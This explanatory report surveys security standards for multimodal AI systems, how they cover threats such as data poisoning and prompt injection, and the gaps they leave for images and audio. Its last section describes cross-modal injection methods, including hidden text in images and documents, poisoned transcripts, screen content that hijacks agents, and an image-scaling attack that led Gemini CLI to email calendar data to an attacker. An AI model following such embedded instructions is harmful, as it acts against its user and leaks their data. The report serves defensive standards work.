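# Security requirements for multimodal AI systems: the threats they cover and what a standard can specify

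## What is a multimodal AI system, and what is a security requirement?

A multimodal AI system is a computer system whose model processes two or more modalities together. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. The system includes the model and the software, data and tools around it. People use these systems to ask questions about photographs, hold spoken conversations, search recordings and, increasingly, have software act on what a camera or microphone picks up. Each modality also gives attackers another way to feed material to the model. Standards bodies, the organisations that write technical rules for industry, have therefore begun to draft security requirements for AI. A requirement is a provision of a standard that a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim it conforms.

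### From a photo and a voice note to one sequence

Suppose someone photographs a concert poster, records an eight-second voice note ("Ana wants to come too, is that a night I'm free?") and types "Put it in my calendar and invite her." The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2026) describes how a current system handles such a mix of image, audio and text.

Software first resamples the voice note to 16,000 measurements a second, whatever rate the phone used, so eight seconds of sound become 128,000 numbers. The software then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond slice and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, which gives about 800 columns. An encoder then condenses these columns into about 50 vectors, one for each 160 milliseconds of speech. An encoder is the part of a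 model that turns an image or sound into vectors, the lists of numbers on which the rest of the model computes. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reports the same sampling rate, slice length and number of bands for a different model, so these settings are fairly ordinary.

The photo goes through similar steps. *OmniVinci* (2025) starts from a vision encoder and adds processing at several scales to handle large photographs. The encoder's version name suggests that it takes squares of 448 pixels a side and divides each into 1,024 patches of 14 pixels a side. For video, the software also samples the frames and drops the rest.

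Because of this preprocessing, the model never receives the file that the person saw or heard. Resampling audio to 16,000 measurements a second removes all sound above 8,000 hertz, and shrinking a photo blends neighbouring pixels. An assessor who gives the model images that are already resized skips this step, and so does not test the whole product.

The typed sentence goes through fewer steps. A tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 250,000 in Qwen3.5-Omni), and the model looks up one vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts the encoders' vectors to the same length as the text vectors so that they can all go in one list. *OmniSIFT* (2026), which sets out the typical architecture, describes chunks of visual and audio tokens interleaved with the textual instructions. In *OmniDrop* (2026), the media vectors enter the language model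 much as text tokens do. The typed sentence, at about ten tokens, is a small part of the list.

The language model then produces its output one token at a time. Some of the output is an answer to the user, and some may be a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments for the surrounding software to execute. Qwen3.5-Omni can start web searches and function calls on its own. For the poster, the calls would read the calendar, create an event and send Ana an invitation, and the results would come back to the model as further input. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on the previous version, describes one part of the model that writes text and another that produces speech, so function calls and safety filters can act on the text before anyone hears it. Such controls act on the output outside the model and can be ordinary software.

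Some products first convert media into text, using text recognition for the poster and transcription for the voice note. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) presents a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and outputs only text, which another program can store, search or filter. This makes inspection easier but doesn't remove an attacker's words, because a sentence printed on the poster also appears in the extracted text. If a filter checks a transcript while the model processes the original audio, the filter and the model can end up with different content.

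### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Suppose the poster has a line of small print at the bottom telling AI assistants to add a certain address to every invitation. The model may follow that instruction, even though the user gave it the poster only to read.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the usual way of giving a model a task and data as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt describing the task, d is the data to work on, and ‖ joins the two. Nothing prevents d from also containing instructions.

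Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an input such as a web form, and a poorly written program includes it in the command sent to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine never executes that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data sections, or by training the model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. David C regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that doesn't distinguish instructions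 from data, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one vector space. The claim applies only to architectures that do not enforce a separation of control from data, so it does not rule out perfect prevention in other designs. Security engineers also usually aim for less than perfect prevention, and the proof does not show how often real attacks succeed. Telephone networks offer a precedent for changing the design. They once took control tones on the same line as the voice, and people who could whistle the right tones could operate the switches. As Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts, this was fixed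 only in the 1980s, when a new signalling system put control commands on a separate channel.

The boundary between instructions and data is harder to draw, even in principle, when a system accepts several modalities. Treating typed text as instructions and all media as data doesn't work for a system that takes instructions through media. OmniVinci sends spoken prompts through the same audio encoder as any other sound, and the Qwen team presents its model's ability to write code from instructions given in video and speech as an advance. A voice assistant has to follow speech, so it needs to establish whose speech it is, and the sound alone may not be enough.

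*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares language models with operating systems, which routinely keep instructions and data apart, and describes achieving the same separation in language models as an open research problem, "if attainable". Even with that separation, a model could still use false data. A poster with a false date or a fraudulent booking address contains no instruction, but the model could copy either into a tool call.

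### The main attacks and the parts of a threat model

The small print on the poster is a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in content it was only meant to process. The attack is called cross-modal injection when an image, sound or video contains the instruction, or when the attacker splits it across modalities. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call an injection indirect if it is in outside material, such as a web page or a document, and enters the prompt through the application.

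A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Usage varies, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a goal or a subclass of prompt injection. For security work, it is useful to separate the two by attacker and target. A user who jailbreaks a model attacks the developer's rules, while the person who printed the poster attacks the user.

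An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes in order to alter the model's output while people notice little or nothing. The poster looks the same to the user, and the system reads Saturday for Friday. Data poisoning happens earlier, during the making of the model: the attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, say a particular logo in the corner of a picture. Backdoors are hard to notice because, as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) points out, the model's overall performance stays the same. (ETSI is a European standards body.)

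These names overlap, since an attacker can compute a perturbation that acts as a jailbreak or an injection. Definitions also differ between documents. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) classifies data poisoning as an "adversarial attack", a term that many researchers reserve for manipulated inputs. ETSI's threat ontology instead sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants the model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, where "reveal" refers to theft of the model or its training data.

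Judging how dangerous an attack is in a given product requires a threat model, because the attack's name gives little indication. A threat model is a statement of what is protected, who attacks, what access and knowledge the attacker has, and what counts as success. ETSI's ontology defines a threat similarly, as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by the agent on the asset. For the poster, the threat model might read as follows.

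- Protected: the user's calendar and contacts.
- Attacker: anyone who can print a poster and put it up where people will photograph it.
- Access and knowledge: control of the picture and nothing else. The attacker doesn't see the assistant's replies, but may own a copy of the same product to practise on.
- Success: the system sends an invitation to an address that the user never named.

Changing one part of a threat model changes the security problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven attackers by their access and knowledge, from a user who can only send prompts and read the answers, through someone who controls outside content or part of the training data, to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings. Different defences matter for each. Rate limits slow down a user who tries thousands of prompts, but they do nothing against an attack that uses a poster and only has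 to work once. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion of success, is therefore meaningful only together with its threat model.

### What standards contain

Standards use a few verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ETSI's drafting rules fix these meanings for its documents, and ETSI bans "must" except in direct citation. Slides on standards committee procedures by JISC/JSA (2026), the Japanese standards organisations, give an example of the difference between "shall" and "should". Before a document reaches its stability date, somebody *shall* submit a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The review behind that recommendation *should* consider whether the document is out of date. An auditor could fault a committee that had no recommendation on file,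 but a committee that never considered whether the document was out of date would still conform.

Standards also contain informative text, such as notes, examples and many annexes, which is explanatory and not binding. It can still matter a great deal to a reader. For example, ETSI's threat ontology lists two technical reports among its informative references and describes them as essential for understanding its scope.

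Whole documents differ in the same way. A technical report explains a subject, for instance by surveying attacks or possible defences, and contains nothing to conform to. A guidance standard has gone through a committee and a vote, but it consists mainly of recommendations. A standard with requirements sets conditions that an assessor can find somebody has failed to meet. More than one kind of document can cover the same subject. For example, ETSI puts the provisions of its AI security baseline in a technical specification and the examples of how to implement them in a separate technical report.

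A document's label doesn't reliably show whether its provisions can be tested. ETSI's threat ontology is a technical specification, but one of its provisions is that AI "shall be considered" in the context of each term in a sentence about how attacks work. An assessor would probably be unable to show that a company had broken that provision.

### What makes a requirement verifiable

Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or a third party, of whether a product or process meets a standard's requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guidance standard from the two main international standards organisations, explains how to write documents that can be used for such checks. It covers testing, inspection, auditing and certification, and recommends that every document have a scope that makes clear whether its requirements apply to a product, a process, a service or an organisation.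 The scope matters when reading a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001, probably the best-known security standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, so a company can be certified without anyone having tested its model by attacking it.

The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), also includes the principle of keeping requirements for the object separate from the methods for checking them and from the rules for the scheme that issues certificates. This suits AI security fairly well, because a committee could replace an outdated test without revising the requirement. But it also allows a committee to publish a requirement for which no test exists. The draft defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, detailed or general. Two further principles are neutrality about who does the checking and comparability of the results.

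A requirement is verifiable if it has a defined object, a method, a pass criterion, and a result that another assessor can repeat. The table applies these four criteria to two illustrative requirements, one from ordinary security and one that a committee might easily write for multimodal systems.

| | "The application shall pass all user input to the database as query parameters" | "The system shall be robust to malicious images" |
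|---|---|---|
| Object | The source code of a named release | Unclear: the model alone, or also the resizing, filters and tools around it |
| Method | List every database call with a code scanner, then read each one | None; the assessor has to devise attacks |
| Pass criterion | No call mixes user input into the text of the command | None; "robust" sets neither a number of attempts nor a tolerable success rate |
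| Repeatable result | A second assessor with the same code should find the same calls | A more skilled assessor, or one with more time, may well find more |

Code scanners miss things, and two assessors may disagree about the first requirement too, but they can settle the disagreement by pointing to a line of code. The second requirement gives them no such evidence to check. Both may have tested "malicious images" even if one tried fifty photographs with printed instructions and the other spent a week trying computed perturbations.

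The database requirement also has an advantage that better drafting can't supply. It specifies a construction, the parameterised query, which engineers know removes the cause of the attack, so an assessor can check for that construction and nobody has to show that attacks fail. If David C is right about language models, no equivalent construction exists inside the model, and whoever writes the image requirement has to either measure attacks or set requirements for the software around the model.

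A threat model would partly fix the sentence. The committee could apply the requirement to the complete product, assume the attacker controls one image and cannot see the replies, count any unauthorised tool call as a successful attack, and set a maximum success rate over a published set of test images. Two assessors could then agree on a result. However, the maker could train the system on those images, and a real attacker could use different ones.

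## Which standards cover multimodal systems, and which threats do they name?

Two security standards specifically for multimodal AI are being drafted at ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A company that wants a finished standard has to use one of the general ones for AI security. These name data poisoning, adversarial inputs and prompt injection as threats, but they mostly don't distinguish between typed text, photos and recordings.

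### Drafts for multimodal systems

Study Group 17 writes ITU-T's security standards, which ITU calls Recommendations. They are voluntary unless a country makes them law. Most of the group's AI drafts follow the traditional approval process. The group first "determines" a text, meaning it considers the text mature. ITU then consults its member states, and the group decides on approval at a later meeting.

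X.sgMMFM is a draft of security guidelines for multimodal foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. According to ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the group's spring meeting, a working party agreed on 2 April 2026 to start the draft, and the full group confirmed this in June. The operator China Unicom then submitted ITU-T's *1st Revised baseline text for X.sgMMFM* (2026), dated 24 August, which only people with an ITU member account can open. The public can see the title, sponsor, dates and approval route, but not which threats the draft names or whether it contains any requirements.

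"Guidelines" in the draft's title suggests recommendations more than requirements, and "foundation models" suggests that the draft covers only the model, though neither term is conclusive. If the draft does cover only the model, the image resizing, transcription and tool calls around it may fall outside its scope.

The ITU-T draft X.sf-VIoT covers connected devices that combine several sensors. Its public work programme entry, *Security framework for vertical IoT devices using multimodal AI systems* (2026), lists cameras, microphones, radar, lidar (distance measurement by laser) and telemetry as examples, in settings that include homes, factories, healthcare, cars and buildings. Study Group 17 registered the draft on 10 June 2026 and plans to finish it in October 2028. South Korea, the Korean institutes KISA and ETRI, and China Mobile support it.

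The framework divides a device's operation into six layers that form a closed loop. The entry lists the layers without defining them, but the terms are common in robotics. For a warehouse robot, they would usually mean the following.

1. **Perception:** software turns camera images and lidar readings into objects, such as a shelf or a person.
2. **World model:** the software keeps an estimate of where those objects are and how they are moving.
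3. **Planning:** it chooses a route.
4. **Control:** it converts the route into motor commands.
5. **Action:** the motors move the robot.
6. **Feedback loop:** the sensors measure the result, and the new readings go back to perception.

This division is useful for security because an attack on one layer can affect another. Suppose an attacker sticks a false sign on a shelf. The camera captures the sign for only a second, but the error may stay in the world model after the sign is out of view, and the robot may drive to a place where it encounters more false signs. The division also helps identify where to put defences. For example, a speed limit near people, enforced in the control layer, works whichever sensor the attacker fooled.

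According to the entry, the standard will cover threats, security capabilities and requirements for each layer. The entry doesn't indicate whether the perception layer will have separate provisions for cameras, microphones and radar, which fail in different ways. South Korea submitted *Proposed revised text and new appendix I for X.sf-VIoT* (2026) to ITU-T on 24 August, and it is also open only to account holders.

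The same ITU-T study group has already published a report on some of these topics, *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025), known as XSTR.saAIoT, which is publicly available. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. It names data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial perturbations and model theft as threats. It also warns that shrinking a model to fit on a small device can make it more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

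In one of the report's examples, an attacker uses a strong magnetic field to disturb a current sensor in a power grid, so the model misjudges the load and the system wrongly cuts the power. No filter on text or images would catch this. The report doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, even though it lists images, video, audio and text among the data that devices collect. Its examples of devices include smart speakers, which are an obvious target for spoken prompt injection if they run a language model.

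The report also sorts threats differently from X.sf-VIoT. Its five layers (hardware, system, data, network and application) describe where in the technology a weakness lies, whereas those of X.sf-VIoT follow a decision from the sensor to the motor. The report puts the whole attack on the power grid, from the magnetic field to the wrong power cut, under the hardware layer. X.sf-VIoT would separate the disturbed reading from the resulting decision and action, which should make it easier to see where a defence could interrupt the attack.

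ITU-T has finished one document on multimodal models, but it appears to cover quality rather than security. *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (2026), or F.748.74, has been in force since June 2026. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the framework tests how well a model perceives, understands and generates content. Its metrics include word error rate, the share of words that a transcript gets wrong, and BLEU, which compares generated text with reference text. A model that accurately reads the small print on the concert poster would do well on such a test even if it then followed the instructions in it. ITU's general framework for assessing foundation models, F.748.77, lists security as a criterion, but the description of the multimodal framework doesn't mention it.

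More drafts are coming. ITU-T's summary of the June meeting lists 71 new work items from 78 proposals. Eighteen of the new items fall under the study group's AI security topic, including a framework for physical AI systems and several drafts on AI agents. X.sf-VIoT belongs to a different topic, the security of connected devices, so the maker of a household robot may eventually find the same attack in three or four Recommendations, possibly under different names. South Korea and China wrote about two thirds of the 221 contributions to the meeting, and the United States wrote one, so the drafts will probably reflect the products and concerns of Korean and Chinese companies. It is uncertain how much regulators elsewhere will use them.

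### General standards and guidance

X.2211 is the ITU-T document that comes closest to a general list of requirements for AI security. Its work-programme entry, ITU-T's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), divides an AI system's life cycle into six stages: planning, data preparation, model design, training, deployment, and operation with maintenance. The Recommendation is meant to provide detailed requirements for countering threats across all six stages. Study Group 17 determined the text on 10 June 2026 but had not approved it when ITU-T last updated the entry on 15 October.

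The group will probably decide at its next plenary meeting, which runs from 20 to 29 January 2027. ITU-T had also provisionally scheduled short online plenaries for October and December, but those were for announcements and correspondence. Approval isn't automatic; in June the group approved ten Recommendations but not an eleventh, on digital watermarking. The public entry for X.2211 lists no individual threats or modalities.

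X.2213, which the group determined at the same time, gives guidelines for services that use generative AI. ITU-T's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024) lists prompt injection, jailbreaking, attacks on programming interfaces and supply chain attacks, as well as data and model threats in general. It mentions "multiple modalities" only to describe what generative AI can produce, although the modalities a system takes as input matter more for injection.

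ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, is the main international document on attacks against AI. It provides guidance rather than requirements. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent description, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion (misleading the model with crafted inputs), model theft, prompt injection and attacks that reveal training data. For each threat, the standard describes the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it in about a page. One annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and affected assets.

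With a page per threat, 27090 has little room to treat images, sound and text separately, and none of its clause or annex titles refers to modalities. That may matter for other standards, because other committees build on it. The Korean editors of X.2211 describe their requirements as an addition to the "high-level mitigations" of 27090, and a European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from an earlier version of 27090. If 27090 treats prompt injection as one threat whether it arrives in text, images or sound, committees that borrow from it have to distinguish the modalities themselves.

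ETSI has published the most complete requirements so far. Its technical specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025, sets out 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones across five phases of a system's life. In its announcement, ETSI named data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" and weaknesses in data management as the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. In December 2025, it published the successor, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, traces the text to the UK government's Code of Practice on AI cyber security and to guidelines by the British and American cyber security agencies.

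The scope of EN 304 223, an ETSI standard, includes deep neural networks such as generative AI, so it covers multimodal systems but doesn't distinguish them from other AI systems. "EN" means that it is a European Standard, which national standards bodies adopt as their own. This doesn't give it any effect under the AI Act, and Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company can use EN 304 223 as a baseline or write it into a contract, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies with the Act.

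The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. The 2025 edition defines terms and classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI, including evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection. It imposes no requirements. It sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes it a good source for a threat model, but the reader has to add the modality.

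### Article 15(5) of the AI Act and the draft that supports it

The European draft prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, is the only document here meant to support a particular law, the EU's AI Act. Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include many of those that employers use in hiring or banks use to judge creditworthiness.

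The article then lists AI-specific weaknesses and attacks. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The list doesn't name prompt injection or refer to modalities. A personal calendar assistant like the one that reads the concert poster is probably not high-risk, so Article 15(5) wouldn't apply to it.

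The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, as *The National Law Review* reported that month, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 15(5) sets out what a provider must achieve but gives no test for it. A harmonised standard would fill part of that gap. The European Commission requests such a standard and, once it is satisfied with the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume their systems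 meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but then they have to show that these are good enough.

prEN 18282 doesn't have this effect yet. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft itself, carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, opened the public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and in Germany the comment period ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A June catalogue entry from CEN-CENELEC marks the draft as not harmonised, gives the enquiry as its latest stage and plans publication for 12 January 2027. If CEN and CENELEC keep to that date, providers will have less than eleven months between publication and the first application date, and the Commission still has to cite the standard within that time.

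The draft's structure closely follows the law. It has a clause for each of the five items in Article 15(5), each with separate provisions for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. A sixth clause covers threats related to generative AI models. It has no subdivisions and can be little more than a page long, since the contents list puts it on page 35 and the next chapter on page 36. By comparison, the clause on confidentiality attacks runs from page 31 to page 34.

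The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. In the indirect form, the instructions come in data that the system later processes. The notes give documents, web content and retrieved information as examples, and they refer to systems that process "natural language or other structured or unstructured content". A picture or a recording is unstructured content, so the definition covers cross-modal injection, although the notes don't mention either one. The draft's only example with images is in its definition of an adversarial example, where noise patterns mislead an image recognition system.

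Suppose a hiring system reads scanned CVs, and one applicant has added an instruction in faint print to rank that applicant first. Under the draft's definitions, this is an indirect prompt injection. It probably also counts as model evasion, which the draft defines broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. It is less clearly an adversarial example, because that requires a small perturbation of a normal input, and a whole sentence may not qualify.

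If the faint print counts as model evasion, about two pages of provisions apply, with all five kinds of measures, but if it counts only as a threat to generative AI, the provider may have only the short sixth clause to follow. Adding a sentence to the standard would remove this uncertainty if it confirmed that instructions in images, sound and video are prompt injections and identified the measures that apply.

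The chapter on testing has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, red-team exercises (in which testers act as attackers) and acceptance criteria. It has none for prompt injection or particular modalities. The free sample ends with the definitions, so readers need the full draft, which DIN sells from 149.80 euros, to see how strict the provisions are.

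Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows the provider to apply alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. This principle will probably matter a great deal for multimodal systems. It is sensible when the techniques are immature, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in its data. However, assessors may often have to judge the quality of a justification, and they can easily disagree about it.

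### Catalogues by OWASP and Cisco

Security teams also use threat catalogues from organisations other than standards bodies. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition puts prompt injection first, treats jailbreaking as a form of it, and gives data and model poisoning a separate entry. The prompt injection entry includes attacks through images, such as an instruction in a picture that accompanies harmless text. Cisco, the network equipment company, instead gives cross-modal attacks their own class in its taxonomy of AI threats.

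There is a good case for OWASP's approach. The weakness is the same whether an instruction arrives as text or as pixels, and some of the best defences work for both, such as asking the user before the system sends an invitation. Giving every carrier its own class would also make the list long, and the list would need another entry whenever a product gained a new sensor.

Cisco's separate class for cross-modal attacks is more useful to someone planning a test. A tester who sees only "prompt injection" on a list may try fifty typed prompts and a web page and stop there. If cross-modal attacks are listed separately, the tester at least has to explain why the camera and the microphone were left out. The separate class can also cover an instruction that the attacker splits between a picture and a sound, which a filter checking each input separately may miss. Usefulness for testing seems the stronger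 consideration for a standard that assessors will use, though listing the input channels within a single prompt injection clause would achieve much the same.

### How long the documents take

Most of these documents take between two and four years.

| Document | Work began | Latest stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022 | Published October 2026 | About 4 years |
| ITU-T X.2211 | September 2023 | Determined June 2026 | 2 years 9 months to this stage |
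| ITU-T X.2213 | March 2024 | Determined June 2026 | 2 years 3 months to this stage |
| prEN 18282 | October 2024 | Enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | 2 years 3 months if on time |
| ITU-T X.sf-VIoT | June 2026 | Under study, completion planned for October 2028 | 2 years 4 months if on time |

Attacks and products change faster than standards. When work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, few people had used a chatbot that could process photos. Committees update drafts as they work, and the finished standard covers prompt injection. But every addition needs agreement, and late additions tend to be short, which may be why prEN 18282 covers generative AI so briefly.

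ETSI was much quicker, taking eight months to get from its technical specification to the European Standard. Those eight months leave out much of the drafting, because ETSI could work from a text that the UK government had already consulted on in 2024.

DIN dates the start of the project on prEN 18282 to 2 October 2024, and the draft went to enquiry more than eight months after its due date of 27 August 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 on an exceptional, temporary shortcut for AI standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the formal vote and publish. They would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which the committee would start work on immediately.

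If a national body pointed out in summer 2026 that the notes on prompt injection don't mention images or sound, and the committee skipped the vote, the first edition would be published without that correction for multimodal systems. Providers could then follow an incomplete standard and still benefit from the presumption of conformity once the Commission had cited it. Delaying the standard to correct it also has a drawback, because providers would have to interpret Article 15(5) without it in the meantime.

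CEN and CENELEC might still hold a formal vote on prEN 18282. A related standard on quality management for AI providers, EN 18286, was about to go to enquiry in October 2025, and its formal vote closed seven or eight months later, on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the same pace, a vote on prEN 18282 would close around the turn of the year, so publication on 12 January 2027 looks difficult unless the committee skips the formal vote.

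### Threats against documents

The table compares the documents from the standards bodies by the threats they name. "Implied" means that a broader term or definition covers the threat, and "absent" applies only to the text in the second column.

| Document | Text compared | Data poisoning | Adversarial perturbation | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Cross-modal injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
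| ITU-T X.sgMMFM | Title only | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available |
| ITU-T X.sf-VIoT | Summary, which names no attacks | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available |
| ITU-T X.2211 | Summary, which names no attacks | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available | Text not available |
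| ITU F.748.74 | Summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ITU-T X.2213 | Summary | Implied | Implied | Named | Named | Absent |
| ITU-T XSTR.saAIoT | Full text | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Description by ISO27001security | Named | Named, as evasion | Named | Implied | Absent |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Contents list, scope and definitions | Named | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
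| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Scope and announcements | Named | Implied | Named | Absent | Absent |

Data poisoning and prompt injection each appear by name in four rows. Cross-modal injection appears in none, and only prEN 18282 has a definition broad enough to cover it. The full texts of the ETSI and ISO/IEC standards may well contain a note or an example about images, so "absent" is weaker evidence in those rows than for XSTR.saAIoT. Still, it is significant that the committees left modalities out of their scopes, clause titles and lists of main risks.

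The missing name is more likely to cause problems when a provider decides what to test than when the product is assessed or a case reaches court. The examples in prEN 18282 are documents, web content and retrieved information, and a provider who tests only those three can reasonably claim to have followed the text, even if the product also has a camera and a microphone. A court or an experienced assessor would probably read the definitions more broadly and accept that an instruction in a picture is an instruction in data.

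None of the public texts in the table clearly requires suppliers to test for prompt injection through images and sound. X.sgMMFM is the document most likely to close this gap, since it is entirely about multimodal models. Until Study Group 17 finishes it, a company that buys a multimodal system can ask the supplier which inputs its prompt injection tests covered.

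## How can text or speech inside an image or recording take control of a model?

The simplest cross-modal injections are ordinary writing or speech that the model follows as if it were part of its task. The attacker only needs a way to get a picture, document or recording to the model, not access to the user's account or the model's internals. In published tests, the best current models rarely follow injected instructions, while the weakest nearly always do within 15 tries. Most of these tests cover text and screens, so much less is known about injections through sound.

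### Writing in pictures, documents and screens

The small print on the concert poster works as an attack because developers train these models to read text in images. People want an assistant that can handle receipts, street signs and slides, so the encoder's vectors preserve words, including those on the poster. The attacker needs only a printer or a text editor.

A product may check the user's typed request with a text filter, which looks for suspicious phrases or runs a small classifier. An image file stores any text in the picture as pixels, so the filter has no characters to check. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) count images among the channels that text-based filtering cannot cover in *Prompt Injection 2.0*. They work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences against prompt injection, so they have an interest in the threat looking serious, but this point follows from how image files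 store text.

Attackers can also hide text from people in documents, for example as invisible text or in metadata fields. McHugh and colleagues mention researchers who put hidden prompts in their academic papers so that AI systems used in peer review would write favourable reviews. In this case, the attacker is the author, whom the journal has invited to submit a document, and the victim is anyone who relies on the review.

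Screens expose a model to even more text from outside sources. When an agent operates a computer, software takes a screenshot, the model reads it and chooses a click or a keystroke, and the software carries out that action and takes another screenshot. Everything visible goes into the model, including adverts and messages from strangers. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker places content in an ad slot or in a block of a web page that a merchant controls. In *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), the attacker has no special privileges on the victim's phone and controls only some of the content inside existing apps.

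A list of approved websites doesn't stop these attacks. The shop is genuine and the agent is supposed to be there, but the site shows content from people the user has no reason to trust.

### Speech and transcripts

An attacker might speak instructions in a podcast, a voicemail or a meeting that an assistant is recording. Again, a filter on typed text has nothing to check. A filter on a transcript helps only if the model works from the same transcript.

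Videos add another route because many come with a transcript that software can read instead of processing the audio. McHugh and colleagues cite attacks on systems that process YouTube transcripts, in which a modified transcript contained the attacker's instructions. Someone who plays such a video to check it may hear nothing unusual, because the instructions are only in the transcript.

Voice assistants are harder to protect because they have to follow spoken instructions, and speech from a background television can be as clear as the user's.

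There seems to be much less research on injection through audio than through screens. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns attacks that people don't notice and that work regardless of context. An imperceptible attack is closer to a computed perturbation than to a spoken sentence. But an attacker may not need to hide the speech, because people often give an assistant a long recording so that they don't have to listen to it, and can miss even a plainly audible instruction. Good results on screenshots don't show that a product resists audio injection.

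### Text that appears when an image shrinks

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, shows that an image can look harmless to the user but contain readable instructions by the time the model receives it. The attack exploits the way software resizes large images.

To shrink an image, software computes each new pixel from several old ones. One common method, bicubic interpolation, uses a four-by-four block of pixels and gives some of them much more weight than others. An attacker can therefore change only the few pixels with the most weight. These scattered changes are hard to see at full size, especially in dark parts of the picture, but they dominate the shrunken image and make letters stand out from the background.

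The attacker has to know how the target shrinks images, because the methods differ and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked out which method a target used by sending it test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the results. An attacker could do this on their own copy of a product before sending the finished picture to a victim.

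In the main demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links apps, and a default setting approved every tool call without asking the user. The hidden text led the assistant to email data from the user's calendar to the attacker. Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark, among others. It gave no success rates, and the companies may have changed their products since.

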